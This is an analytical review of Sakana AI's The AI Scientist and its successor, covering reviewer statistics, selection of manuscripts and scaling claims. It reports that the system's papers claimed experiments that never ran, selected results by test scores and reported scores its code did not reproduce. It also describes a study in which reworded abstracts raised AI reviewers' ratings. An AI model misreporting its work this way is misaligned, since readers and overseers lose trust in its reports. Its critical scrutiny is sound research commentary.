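Lu and colleagues called the 2024 build's F1 score of 0.57 "superhuman" because the human figure was 0.49. In *Nature*, they again set the reviewer's 0.62 against 0.49, and report a statistically significant lead. But F1 depends on how many good papers there are to find. If $a$ is the share of papers that the conference accepted, $m$ the false negative rate and $f$ the false positive rate, then

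$$F_1=\frac{2a(1-m)}{a+a(1-m)+(1-a)f}.$$

At NeurIPS, $a$ was 0.27, and the human error rates of $m=0.52$ and $f=0.17$ give 0.49. The ICLR sets contain more accepted papers, so a committee with exactly the same error rates would score higher on them:

| Papers | Share accepted | Human error rates | Accept everything | Automated Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 | 27% | 0.49 | 0.42 | – |
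| ICLR 2022 | 37% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| ICLR 2017–2024 | 35% | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| ICLR 2025 | 44% | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

The published reviewer keeps a lead, but it shrinks from 0.13 to 0.09 on the older papers and from 0.18 to 0.10 on those from 2025. The 95 per cent margin of error on each of its scores is 0.09. The 2024 build's lead shrinks to 0.03, within its margin of 0.05, so the claim of superhuman performance does not hold up. (The share for ICLR 2022 follows from the build's accuracy and error rates. The "reject everything" row in the preprint implies 41 per cent, which would put the human score at 0.56 and leave even less of a lead.)

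A reviewer can also raise its F1 score by accepting more papers. On the 2025 papers, a program that accepted everything would score 0.61, higher than a committee with the human error rates. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted nearly every paper and scored 0.55, above the human 0.49, though its balanced accuracy was barely better than chance. Part of the published reviewer's lead in F1 therefore comes from its leniency.

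Another comparison in the preprint has a similar problem. The machine's scores had a correlation of 0.18 with the average human score for a paper, while two individual reviewers had a correlation of only 0.14. Lu and colleagues took this as a sign that the machine agrees with the average reviewer more closely than people agree with each other. But an average of several scores contains less noise than a single score, so it is easier to agree with. If any two people correlate at $r=0.14$, one person should correlate with the average of three others at

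$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{(1+2r)/3}}\approx 0.21,$$

which is slightly higher than the machine's figure.

The human figures come from NeurIPS and may not apply to ICLR. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison "is not exact", but ICLR is the only major machine learning conference that publishes all its decisions, and it has run no experiment like the one at NeurIPS. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise in ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025 by simulating pairs of committees. With three reviewers each, the simulated committees for 2021 disagreed about as often as the real ones at NeurIPS. This suggests that the overall level of disagreement is similar at the two conferences, but it doesn't show that the split between false positives and false negatives is the same.

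### Papers the model may have seen before

ICLR's papers, reviews and decisions are public, so a language model may have been trained on them. It could then recall that a paper had been accepted instead of assessing it. To check for this, Lu and colleagues compared o4-mini's balanced accuracy on papers from before and after its training cutoff. It was 69 per cent for papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66 per cent for those from 2025. They concluded that memorisation had at most a minimal effect.

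The evidence fits that conclusion. The margins of error are 4 and 3 percentage points, so the drop could be due to chance. The false negative rate also stayed at 17 per cent. If the model had been recognising well-known accepted papers, it should have wrongly rejected more of the accepted papers that were new to it. The check can't separate the effect of memory from that of other changes between the years, such as a different mix of papers. The 66 per cent figure is still the better estimate for new work, because memory cannot have raised it.

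The 2024 test had no such clean set of papers. It also used the rejected papers as originally submitted but the accepted ones only in their final, revised form, a weakness that Lu and colleagues acknowledged. The revisions may have made the accepted papers easier for the automated reviewer to recognise than they had been for the committee.

### Why machine-written papers are a different test

All of this validation used papers written by people. In those papers, clear writing and sound work probably go together, because a person who describes an experiment in detail has usually run it. A reviewer can therefore predict conference decisions fairly well from clarity and detail. But a language model can describe an experiment in the same detail when it was never run, as it did with temperature scaling in one of the rejected workshop papers.

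The Automated Reviewer reads the manuscript, but many of The AI Scientist's worst faults are in the code. This was true of the dual-scale diffusion and StyleFusion papers, which both scored 5. A human committee with only the PDFs might also have missed these faults, so agreement with human committees is a poor guide to whether the reviewer can detect them. The language model that audited projects for Luo and colleagues also needed the logs and code to do better than guessing.

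A direct test of the Automated Reviewer would need to compare its scores with the verdicts of people who had inspected the code behind a large set of machine-written papers. The workshop provided human scores for only three of The AI Scientist's papers.

The published system also has OpenAI's o4-mini review papers that another OpenAI model may have written. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study with 45 scientists, examined the related problem of how well GPT-5.4 could assess criticisms in reviews by GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 was more accurate about whether criticisms were correct when assessing GPT-5.2's reviews than when assessing AI reviews in general (90.0 against 85.3 per cent), but less accurate about whether they were significant (52.5 against 59.4). Sharing a model family can therefore affect these two judgements differently, which a single overall score would not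 show.

### Evidence that AI reviews have become very good

Language models have improved as reviewers since o4-mini came out. The best results so far are from King and Worthington (2026), *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They used 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts well to comment on drafts before authors submit them to a journal. The experts had written 134 reviews, which most authors rated highly. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts, in one condition with the experts' instructions and in another with a specially written prompt and web access.

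GPT-5.5 then compared the reviews in pairs. It judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. King and Worthington report that the AI review won in 87 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the aspect. The AI reviews contained incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews and cited no invented sources.

A language model might prefer text written by other language models, so the researchers also asked three former journal editors to judge ten of the pairs without knowing who had written each review. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, the editors also preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases. Ten pairs is a small sample, but the editors' agreement makes it less likely that the result only reflects a bias in the model judge.

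These reviews had a different purpose from the Automated Reviewer's. rapidPeer asks its reviewers for helpful suggestions and tells them not to concentrate on whether a paper meets a particular standard. A review can contain correct, useful comments and still end in the wrong verdict. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the advice led to better papers.

The project page of Carnegie Mellon University's Paper Reviewer calls agreement on whether to accept a paper a shallow way to judge AI reviews, because it doesn't show whether the criticisms are useful. When scientists assessed the individual criticisms instead, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best-rated human reviewer on 48.6 per cent of papers. This result supports using language models for feedback, but it shows little about the accuracy of their accept-or-reject decisions.

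### Evidence that the verdicts are unreliable

In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) tested verdicts more directly by having four language models review 200 articles that journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* had published in 2026. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6 per cent of reviews, but the share ranged from 17.5 per cent for one model to 100 per cent for another. Asking for revisions to a published article is not necessarily a mistake, but the differences between models are harder to defend because all four read the same articles.

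Hamroun also planted one serious methodological or statistical flaw in the text of each article, where a reviewer needed no code to find it. The worst model found 17.0 per cent of these flaws and the best found 60.5 per cent.

*APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models can be much more consistent than the human committees at NeurIPS, whereas Hamroun found that models disagree. Both findings may hold, because the judges in *APRES* compared two papers at a time and did not have to decide whether either was good enough. Models may agree fairly well on which of two papers is better and still disagree on how good a paper must be to be accepted. If so, the Automated Reviewer's scores are more useful for ranking papers than for claiming that one would be accepted. Consistency also doesn't show that the models' judgments are right.

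Authors can also raise AI reviewers' ratings without improving the research. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took rejected papers, half written by people and half by AI, and reworded only the abstracts. Ratings rose by a statistically significant amount for more than a third of the papers, typically by about one point out of ten. Scores for soundness rose too, though the experiments were unchanged. Ananya (2026) brought the problem to a wider audience in July with *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, published in *Science News*.

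Li and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, so the size of the effect on the Automated Reviewer is unknown. A one-point effect would matter, because in the 2024 experiments the language models with the best and worst average scores were only 1.4 to 1.7 points apart, depending on the template. A newer model could earn higher scores for research of the same quality just by writing more persuasive abstracts, even if The AI Scientist was not trying to game its reviewer.

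## The Nature paper of March 2026

The *Nature* paper covers both systems, and much of it repeats material from the two preprints on the designs, the dual-scale diffusion paper and the workshop experiment. The new results in the main text are the Automated Reviewer's newer validation, scores for papers written with different language models, and scores for different amounts of search. The supplement also has new figures, some of which change the interpretation of the earlier work.

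### The manuscripts behind the three submissions

The April 2025 preprint left out how many runs the developers had chosen from. Lu and colleagues give the numbers in the supplement:

| Submitted paper | Ideas | Experiment runs | Manuscripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25 | 8 | 24 |
| Label noise and calibration | the same 25 | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

The developers generated 161 ideas, 30 experiment runs and 37 manuscripts, and submitted three papers, one of which passed. The preprint had reported about forty ideas. Nearly all of the difference is in the number of applied ideas, which went from about twenty to 136.

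The successful paper was one of 24 manuscripts on its subject. If one manuscript in ten were good enough for the workshop, 24 independent attempts would produce at least one good enough manuscript 92 per cent of the time. If one in twenty were, the figure would be 71 per cent. These percentages are too high because manuscripts on the same idea are not fully independent, but one success in 24 attempts is still compatible with a low success rate.

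Clune told Scientific American that a paper costs about $140 to produce, roughly nine times the figure Sakana AI gave for the 2024 version. If each of the 30 experiment runs cost that much, producing the paper that passed took about $4,200, plus the time people spent reading the manuscripts.

### Lower scores for the 2024 papers

The supplement also has new scores for the papers from the 2024 runs, evidently because the reviewer based on o4-mini had replaced the one based on GPT-4o. The new scores cover 269 papers instead of 290, and the table combines them across the three templates.

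| Model that wrote the papers | Mean score, preprint | Mean score, *Nature* supplement | Highest score, preprint | Highest score, *Nature* supplement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.76 | 3.08 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.31 | 2.70 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 3.22 | 2.70 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.18 | 1.18 | 3 | 2 |

Every model's average score fell by 0.5 to 1 point. The best paper in Sonnet's diffusion run went from 6 to 4 or lower, and none of the 269 papers now scores above 5. Sonnet's diffusion run had been the only support for the 2024 claim that the system could write papers good enough for a top conference. Lu and colleagues do not repeat the claim in *Nature*.

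Sonnet stayed at the top and Llama at the bottom, so the two reviewers broadly agree on which models write better papers, but they differ on how good the papers are. The lower scores may well be more accurate, since many of Llama's papers lacked whole sections.

The reviewer's decisions also depend heavily on its prompt. When Lu and colleagues told it to reject papers if uncertain, its false positive rate fell from 45 to 18 per cent, but its false negative rate rose from 15 to 41 per cent. When they told it to accept papers if uncertain, the false positive rate rose to 88 per cent. They kept the prompt without either instruction because balanced accuracy had hardly improved. The stricter prompt would have matched the human committee's error rates more closely, but the reviewer would have accepted far fewer papers.

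With its standard instructions, the reviewer put all three workshop papers below the bar for a conference. After the developers adjusted the prompt to workshop standards, it put one above the bar, the same one that the human reviewers favoured. Picking one of the three at random would have given the same result a third of the time, so this is weak evidence that the adjustment works.

### Scores by language model

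To measure the effect of better language models, Lu and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with models released between mid-2023 and mid-2025, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They scored the resulting papers with the Automated Reviewer and fitted a line to the scores against model release date. Papers by newer models scored higher. They write that papers by recent models approach "borderline acceptability" for a workshop, which on their scale means a score of about 4. NeurIPS labels that score "borderline reject". They acknowledge that there is no exact conversion between conference and workshop scores.

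The fit has an $R^2$ of 0.517, so the release date accounts for about 52 per cent of the variation in scores. The rest comes from other factors, such as differences between models released around the same time, the choice of ideas, and luck in the experiments and reviews. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, is a small, cheap model, and there is little reason to expect it to match the best model released around the same time.

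Each average for the 2024 version comes from only three papers, one for each of three ideas, and each average for the 2025 version comes from only six, two for each of three ideas. If scores vary by about one point from paper to paper, the standard error is 0.58 points with three papers and 0.41 with six. The figure's legend labels the shaded band a 95 per cent confidence interval, but the caption labels it the standard error. If the caption is right, the 95 per cent interval is about twice as wide as the band.

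The developers report a P value below 0.00001. This is the probability of getting a correlation at least as strong if release date and score were unrelated. An $R^2$ of 0.517 corresponds to a correlation of 0.72, which would give a P value of about 0.006 with the 13 points labelled in the figure. A value below 0.00001 requires about 30 observations, so the calculation probably counted papers individually. But six papers by the same model are not independent evidence about release dates, because all six will score high if that model happens to suit the system well. The trend is probably real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the published P value suggests.

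### Two systems on one line

The line also combines the 2024 version, which had a code template, with the 2025 version, which did not. The two versions worked on different subjects, with the 2025 runs using image collections such as Waterbirds and CelebA. If older models mostly ran one version and newer models the other, some of the slope would reflect the change of version. That change could have made the slope steeper or shallower, because the developers warned that the 2025 version does not necessarily write better papers. A separate line for each version would have avoided the problem.

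Other settings changed along with the models. According to Lu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 could write up to 20,000 tokens of code at a time, compared with 8,192 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first two stages of the search had 16 nodes in some runs and 20 in others. The higher token limit is partly a benefit of the newer model, but the number of nodes doesn't depend on the model.

The supplement's list of models differs slightly from the figure's labels. It adds GPT-3.5 Turbo and omits Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each appear twice in the figure, perhaps once for each system.

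Sakana AI called the result "a clear scaling law". In machine learning, a scaling law is usually an equation that predicts performance from something researchers can increase, such as computing power or training data, and it usually holds over a wide range. Sakana AI's trend instead uses release date, which reflects many changes at once, and two years of dates provide little evidence of how long the trend will last.

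### Scores by amount of search

The other new experiment used only Claude Sonnet 4 and varied the number of nodes in the main research and ablation stages. The developers ran the main stage once with 16 nodes and saved the results. They then picked the best of the first 2, 4, 8 or all 16 nodes, as if the search had stopped there, and ran the ablation stage from that node with the same number of nodes, for totals of 4, 8, 16 and 32 across the two stages.

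This design is sensible because every budget starts from the same search on the same ideas, so differences between the ideas can't explain the trend. Scores improved with more nodes, and Lu and colleagues call the correlation strong, but the effect is small. The vertical axis runs from 3.2 to 4.0, so the best and worst averages differ by at most 0.8 points. All four averages lie between "reject" and "borderline reject" on the NeurIPS scale.

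The graph gives $n=30$ for each budget. These are 30 reviews, not 30 papers: the developers produced two papers for each of three ideas and had the reviewer score each paper five times. The error bars treat the reviews as independent. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $\rho$ is the correlation between two reviews of the same paper, the standard error should be

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{30}}\sqrt{1+4\rho}.$$

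With a correlation of 0.5, the bars should be 1.7 times as long. If the reviewer gave a paper the same score every time, the bars should be 2.2 times as long, because the extra reviews would add no information. Even the 2.2 figure doesn't account for all the papers coming from only three ideas.

The horizontal axis also makes the increase in computing look larger than it was. It shows an eightfold increase in nodes but leaves out those from the first two stages, which every run had already gone through. If those stages had the same budgets as in the comparison of models, they could have added 32 to 40 nodes to each run, in which case the total would have less than doubled.

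More search can also raise a score without improving the research, because picking the best of many nodes partly selects for luck. If luck shifts measured accuracy with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of 2 equally good nodes will look 0.6 points better than it is on average, and the best of 16 will look 1.8 points better. Luo and colleagues found that the system relies heavily on test scores when choosing among experiments, so some of these inflated results can end up in the paper. The longer runs also had more ablations to report, which a reviewer would reasonably reward. The published scores don't separate this real benefit from the effect of inflated results.

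### Are better successors likely?

Lu and colleagues write that the trend across models "strongly implies" that future versions will be "substantially more capable". The evidence doesn't support a claim this strong, because the Automated Reviewer doesn't see the code. A newer model that made the same mistakes but wrote more clearly and described its experiments in more detail would get a higher score.

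The trend also covers only finished papers. A model that completed one project in ten and wrote it up well would look better in the figure than one that completed every project and wrote average papers. This may not affect a claim about the system's best work, but it matters to someone who wants to rely on the system.

Meng and colleagues tested the 2025 version with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model newer than any in the figure. The best programs beat the published human results on most of the problems, but more than half of the papers the team could check reported a score that their code did not reproduce. The scores cannot be used to extend the developers' line because the tasks and the reviewer were different from those in *Nature*.

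The developers also make an argument that does not depend on their reviewer. They cite a finding by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, that the length of tasks AI can "reliably complete" doubles every seven months. They expect this trend to remove many of the implementation and debugging problems. Progress on coding benchmarks since then supports this expectation. However, METR's headline measure is the length of task a model completes half the time, which is a low standard of reliability for research.

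The prediction that its successors would be more capable was therefore reasonable, but mainly because of what language models could do outside the project. For a better test within the project, the researchers could have asked people to judge randomly chosen papers from older and newer models, along with the code, without telling them which model had written each paper.

### How the claims changed

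| Date | Title | Main claim about the papers |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | *Towards Fully Automated Open-Ended Scientific Discovery* | They can exceed a top conference's acceptance threshold, according to the automated reviewer |
| April 2025 | *Workshop-Level Automated Scientific Discovery via Agentic Tree Search* | One scored high enough for acceptance at a workshop |
| March 2026 | *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* | One passed the first round of review for a workshop that accepted 70 per cent of submissions |

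The wording in the title changed from "scientific discovery" to "AI research", which better describes a system that has only done machine learning. The claim about quality also became more modest, although the evidence was better because human reviewers, rather than the developers' own program, judged the work. The abstract of the *Nature* paper now gives the workshop's acceptance rate right after stating that the system's paper passed review.

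The main text is more open about people's part in the result. In the April 2025 preprint, the developers had written that everything after the choice of topic happened "without any human intervention". In *Nature*, Lu and colleagues state that they "manually filtered the most promising outputs at each stage". They still present the system as achieving "full end-to-end automation of the scientific process". This is fair only in the sense that the system can carry out every step, because people still had to sort the output.

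The *Nature* text also describes the workshop paper as "an example of" a fully AI-generated paper that passed peer review, and no longer claims it was the first. The developers still seem to consider it the first. Lu and colleagues called it "the first instance" in a version they posted in June 2026, and the Vector Institute repeated the claim in July. Clune also told *Nature*'s news team that his group was the first to show that AI could do the entire process behind a paper, according to Briefly's *How to build an AI Scientist*, a digest of the story.

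Sakana AI was less restrained in its announcement. It described the workshop's peer review as rigorous without mentioning the 70 per cent acceptance rate or the selection of manuscripts, and suggested that such systems could lead to "curing all diseases" and "exploring the stars". The *Nature* paper also contains some grand language, including "the dawn of a new era", which the company used too.

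### The failures that remain

In the limitations section, Lu and colleagues write that the system cannot yet meet the standards of top publications, or consistently those of workshops. They list the following common failures:

- naive or underdeveloped ideas
- code that does not correctly implement the main idea
- too little methodological rigour
- errors in the experiments
- the same figure in the main text and the appendix
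- hallucinations, such as inaccurate citations

Most of these problems also appeared in the 2024 preprint. Duplicate figures are easy to detect automatically, but an incorrect implementation can undermine the whole paper, as the incorrectly implemented penalty did in the accepted workshop submission.

In the supplement, Lu and colleagues expect better models to solve many of the difficulties with coding, debugging and keeping a long project consistent, but they are less confident about originality. The system combines known concepts and explores variations, but has shown no sign of forming a hypothesis that would change how a field thinks. It also lacks what they call taste, the ability to tell whether a strange result is a bug or a discovery. They also warn that AI hallucinates and is easily fooled, problems that have proved hard to overcome and could continue to make the system's output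 untrustworthy.

The compositional regularisation paper is a good example of the system's lack of judgement. The network with attention answered every test question correctly, and a researcher would have wanted to know why. The system described the result as similar to the others and did not investigate it.

The supplement describes the selection process more generously, crediting all three submitted papers with "conceptual soundness, experimental rigor, and professional presentation". This is hard to reconcile with the score of 3 out of 10 that the developers had given two of them.

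The system also can't answer reviewers or revise a paper in response to their comments. This did not count against it at the workshop, which had no formal stage for replies, but it would at a main conference or a journal, where authors usually have to defend and revise their work.

### The referees

*Nature* names three of the paper's referees, Lu Chen, Julian Togelius and Kai Yu, thanks at least one anonymous referee, and makes the reports available. According to an editorial the journal published with the paper, peer review led the developers to expand their account of the system's weaknesses, add ethical considerations and, because people had helped to filter the outputs, tone down their statements about automating the entire research process. The Point, a Gambian newspaper, reprinted most of the editorial as *AI scientists are changing research* (2026).

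These changes match the differences between the preprints and the published paper. However, the published paper only partly scaled back the claims about automation, since it still contains the phrase "full end-to-end automation". The editorial does not connect particular changes with particular referees.

Some passages in the supplement look like answers to referees' questions, although Lu and colleagues don't present them that way. One explains how The AI Scientist differs from OpenAI's Deep Research, which gathers and summarises existing information but cannot run experiments. Another explains why the developers did not let the system exchange arguments with the workshop's reviewers.

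Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, has also commented on AI systems that generate hypotheses and read scientific literature. NYU Tandon's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports his concern about what role would remain for human researchers. His comments were about such systems in general, so they don't show what he thought of this paper.

### Nature's editorial

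The editors called the workshop paper's finding, that a technique had failed to improve how neural networks learn, "unusually underwhelming". They published the *Nature* paper because scientists need to know how AI research assistants work, and what their limits are, to judge how these tools will affect science. This is a good reason to publish a detailed description of the system, including its failures, even if its papers are mediocre.

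According to the editorial, The AI Scientist produced three papers, one of which reached the workshop's standard. This gives too favourable an impression, because the system had written at least 37 papers and the developers submitted only three.

The editors' main worry is about quantity. A program that keeps reanalysing data until it finds something significant could flood conferences, journals and funders with noise. They compare this to P hacking, which means trying different analyses until one happens to give a statistically significant result. If 20 independent analyses each have a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one comes out significant is

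$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

A person has to work for such a result, whereas an automated system can try hundreds of analyses overnight.

The editors also point out that effort and value used to roughly go together in scientific papers. Universities and funders often judge researchers partly by how much they publish, and the editorial notes that nobody has worked out how to allow for AI-inflated output in hiring and promotion. Young scientists may also lose the tasks that teach them their profession. The editors cite research from Tsinghua University in Beijing that found AI makes researchers more productive but narrows the range of topics they study.

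The editorial calls on universities, funders, publishers and researchers to plan for these changes, but its concrete measures are mostly *Nature*'s own rules. Information for Practice's *AI scientists are changing research* (2026) reproduces the passage describing them. The journal requires authors to be open about their use of language models and does not accept a model as an author. When a model contributes to the creative part of a study, the journal encourages authors to submit the prompts and responses with the results.

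Such transcripts could help readers catch some of The AI Scientist's failures, such as a paper including an ablation that was planned but never run. But transcripts of a single successful run would not show how many other runs the authors had discarded. The developers' table of ideas, experiments and manuscripts does show this, and a journal could ask for a similar table with every machine-generated paper.

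### What other scientists thought

Outside scientists disagreed about how much the system had achieved. Jevin West called it "a remarkable technological achievement" that makes people think about what science is, according to Briefly. He also warned that papers of modest originality could flood journals. Sakana AI's David Ha acknowledged in the same story that the output does not match the best human papers.

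Scientific American reported a "lukewarm reception" overall. Jodi Schneider of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that a mediocre graduate student could also get one paper in three into a workshop that accepts 70 per cent. If each of three ordinary papers has a 70 per cent chance, at least one will indeed get in 97 per cent of the time. The magazine reported that the system worked far faster than people, writing a passable paper within 15 hours. Schneider said a graduate student might take a full semester to write a first accepted workshop paper.

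Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London criticised the approach as lacking "any real novelty". Much of the technology did come from elsewhere: the language models from other companies, the coding assistant from Paul Gauthier and the search method from AIDE. The developers connected these parts into a system that goes from an idea to a paper, and then had people who hadn't built it judge the result. That is new engineering and a useful experiment, but not a new machine learning method. Liakata expects the future to lie in systems that let people examine and contribute to the research, rather than in full autonomy.

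Clune called the papers "okay but not great". He thought some of the ideas were truly creative but that the logic, writing and thinking did not fit together well. He expects a period of "slop and garbage" that peer review will have to cope with, followed by AI systems that are far better at science than people. In UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), he describes communities of AI agents that build on their own earlier discoveries. Neither system in the *Nature* paper has been shown to do this. In the 2024 experiments, the developers switched off the part that would have let the system learn from reviews of its earlier papers.

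Conference organisers now have to deal with the first of Clune's two periods. Yanan Sui of Tsinghua University, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that AI-written papers would probably make things "much worse". ICLR's main conference bans papers written purely by AI and requires authors who use AI to explain how. Sui conceded that conferences and journals usually have no reliable way to detect AI-written work, so the rule largely depends on authors being honest.

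## The Agentic Scientist of October 2026

In October 2026, seven months after the *Nature* paper, Sakana AI released a successor called The Agentic Scientist, with its code in a public repository named AI-Scientist-v3. Three of its five authors had also worked on the earlier versions. The research is now planned, run and written up by general coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which let a language model edit a whole software project and run commands in it. People can leave the system to work alone or use it as a tool in their own research.

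Lange and colleagues think autonomous research agents stay too close to their first ideas and then try to raise their scores through a series of small changes, which can reduce research to tuning settings. They also write that the earlier versions of The AI Scientist checked only loosely whether an experiment implemented its idea. This could lead to weak validation and overfitting, where a result looks good only on the data used to select it. They cite the Siegen test, which the *Nature* paper had left out.

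### From a task to a paper

A project starts from a task specification, which contains a working program to improve, a program that scores each new attempt, and rules for the evaluation. A second scoring program can measure the final result after the search ends. If this second program uses separate data, it guards against overfitting and against choosing experiments by their test scores, as the 2025 version did.

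The system can draft a specification from a short description, but this may fail on larger tasks. Lange and colleagues prepared all five tasks in their main comparison by hand. People often still have to supply the starting code and the measure of success, so in this respect the new system is closer to the 2024 version than to the 2025 one.

Several workers then explore different hypotheses in parallel. In each cycle, one agent reads the earlier results and writes a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, a plan, and a rubric of criteria the experiment must meet. A second agent writes and tests the code only after that. The rubric addresses the loose checking in earlier versions. A rubric for the 2024 dual-scale diffusion paper, for example, could have required the local branch to receive all four numbers.

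To widen the search, the workers share their conclusions after each cycle. The system can also periodically clear its history, keeping only the best program, so old results don't bias new ideas.

A controller manages the workers and enforces the checks, but a new program can replace a worker's best one even if it fails the rubric. The scoring program only has to accept it as correct and give it a higher score. The same language model may also do the research and judge it. Lange and colleagues suggest using reviewers from several model families to reduce this circularity.

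After the search, other agents design baselines and ablations for the winning program. Each ablation must isolate one change, and the system can repeat it with several random seeds. The writing agent then must link its claims to the files that support them, and an auditing agent compares the paper with the data in every round of revision. These checks should catch many invented or mixed-up results like those outsiders found in the 2025 version's papers.

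The novelty check has no direct replacement. The system has no explicit literature search until it writes the paper, although the agents often search the web while developing ideas.

### Seventy runs

Lange and colleagues ran the five tasks with 14 combinations of language model and coding agent, 70 runs in all. Each run investigated 20 ideas and ended with a paper, which the Automated Reviewer scored using o4-mini, as in the *Nature* paper.

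Newer models tended to score higher, and this trend was clearer among Claude models than GPT models. The choice of coding agent mattered less. OpenCode, for example, ranked last among the agents running GPT-5.6 Sol but first among those running Claude Opus 5.

The table describes the paper with the highest review score for each task.

| Task | Main result | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Predict future frames of the game Pong | 49% less error than an existing program | Only one random seed per setting |
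| Break a language model's internal activity into separate features | 28.8 to 53.8% less reconstruction error | About 40 times slower to train; worse on a test that alters individual features |
| Classify data in unfamiliar tables | Balanced accuracy rose from 0.606 to 0.778 | Ordinary accuracy fell from 0.781 to 0.766 |
| Learn a procedure for training other networks | Small advantage over the reference method | Close to chance on new images; most of the advantage came from avoiding one failed training run |
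| Search for good settings for other programs | Largest gains where settings include categories or depend on one another | No evidence that it beats an established method on purely numerical settings |

Review scores rose with measured performance on four of the five tasks. The exception was training other networks, where even the best-reviewed paper described a method that barely worked on new images. Across all 70 runs, the rank correlation between review score and performance was 0.44, so the two rankings shared about 19 per cent of their variation. Some correlation is unsurprising, because the reviewer reads the performance figures in the paper.

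### Two longer projects

One longer project started from the paper and code for Doc-to-LoRA, a method that two of the system's authors helped develop. Doc-to-LoRA turns a document into a small set of changes to a language model's parameters, so the model can answer questions about the document without having it in its input. The method splits a long document into chunks, makes a set of changes for each, and merges them all, which can cause the model to confuse facts from different chunks.

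The test documents contained up to four invented facts, each assigning a four-digit number to a named item, and the model had to recall one of the numbers. The Agentic Scientist, running on Claude Opus 5, tried redesigning the network, changing its training and merging the chunks differently, but none of these attempts exceeded 51.7 per cent accuracy. It then used the question to decide which chunk should dominate the merger, and accuracy rose to 90.8 per cent. Two smaller changes raised it to 98.0 per cent.

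This is a useful diagnosis of where the method fails, but the solution makes the problem easier. The original method merges the chunks before it receives the question, so it can reuse the result for any question. The new one has to merge them again for each question. One of the smaller changes divides the document at boundaries set by the program that generated the test data, and ordinary documents may not have such boundaries. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the approach still needs testing beyond this artificial task.

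In the other project, the system looked for a better evolutionary optimiser, an algorithm that improves solutions by varying them. Its design, also made with Claude Opus 5, adds three small neural networks to a simplified form of CMA-ES, an established optimiser. During the search, the system judged designs by how well they trained a simulated robot called Ant. Lange and colleagues then tested the winning design on seven other control tasks, with 16 random seeds for each.

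They report that it matched or exceeded CMA-ES on five of the seven tasks. Judging by the standard errors, it was clearly better on one, worse on two and not clearly different on four. Its biggest loss was on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, where it averaged 861 points and CMA-ES averaged 1,464. The optimiser does work, and it is now part of evosax, Lange's public library of evolutionary methods.

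### The Error Diffusion study

People played a much larger part in the system's one peer-reviewed paper, *Diffusing Blame* (Yamada, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026). It studies Error Diffusion, a way to train neural networks without backpropagation, and the researchers had help from a development version of the system. ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted the paper as a talk.

Backpropagation, the usual way to work out how each connection contributed to an error, sends the error backwards through the network using the same connection strengths as the forward pass. There is little evidence that brains do this. Error Diffusion sends the output error directly to every layer. It also divides the network into excitatory and inhibitory parts and fixes the sign of each connection, to follow the biological principle that a neuron either excites or inhibits the neurons it connects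 to.

The original rule, which Isamu Kaneko published on a web page in 2000, was for choosing between two classes. The Agentic Scientist extended it by assigning each hidden unit to one output. With $C$ outputs, unit $i$ receives the error of output $i \bmod C$, so in a network that recognises the ten digits, unit 23 learns from the error for the digit 3.

The system also found three adjustments that stabilised training. Together they raised accuracy from 50.4 to 96.7 per cent on handwritten digits and from 11.6 to 61.7 per cent on the CIFAR-10 photographs. An earlier study of Error Diffusion had reached about 55 per cent on CIFAR-10 with a simpler network. Direct Feedback Alignment, another alternative to backpropagation, did better on both datasets (97.6 and 69.1 per cent), but it doesn't fix the signs of the connections.

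The researchers chose the subject, the baseline and the benchmarks, and wrote the first rubrics. They also transferred the best program to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, and prepared the new tasks.

Before submission, they checked that the code tested the stated hypotheses and that the tables and figures matched its results. They added statistical analyses and changed a claim that the method "significantly exceeds" backpropagation to say that it performs on par with it. They removed several citations that didn't support the text and added missing ones, including Kaneko's web page. Their edits added about 664 words to the system's draft (17.5 per cent of its length) and deleted 405 (10.7 per cent).

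The three reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject. In response to their comments, the researchers revised the paper more heavily than before, adding about 1,329 words and deleting 630.

The 2025 workshop paper went to its reviewers unedited, so they were scoring the system's own text and experiments. The ALIFE reviewers judged the joint work of people and a program, and nobody knows whether the system's draft would have passed without the corrections. The acceptance is better evidence that researchers can use the system to produce publishable work. The corrections, made before review, also make the ALIFE paper's findings more trustworthy than the workshop paper's.

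The published paper still contains mistakes. It gives the method's score on the game Craftax as 20.9 in one passage and 23.0 in another. The 23.0 figure seems to belong to a variant without fixed signs, and the researchers probably left it in when they added the fixed-sign results after acceptance. They also write that the method's results vary more than backpropagation's in every environment, but on Ant its standard deviation was 835 and backpropagation's was 1,781.

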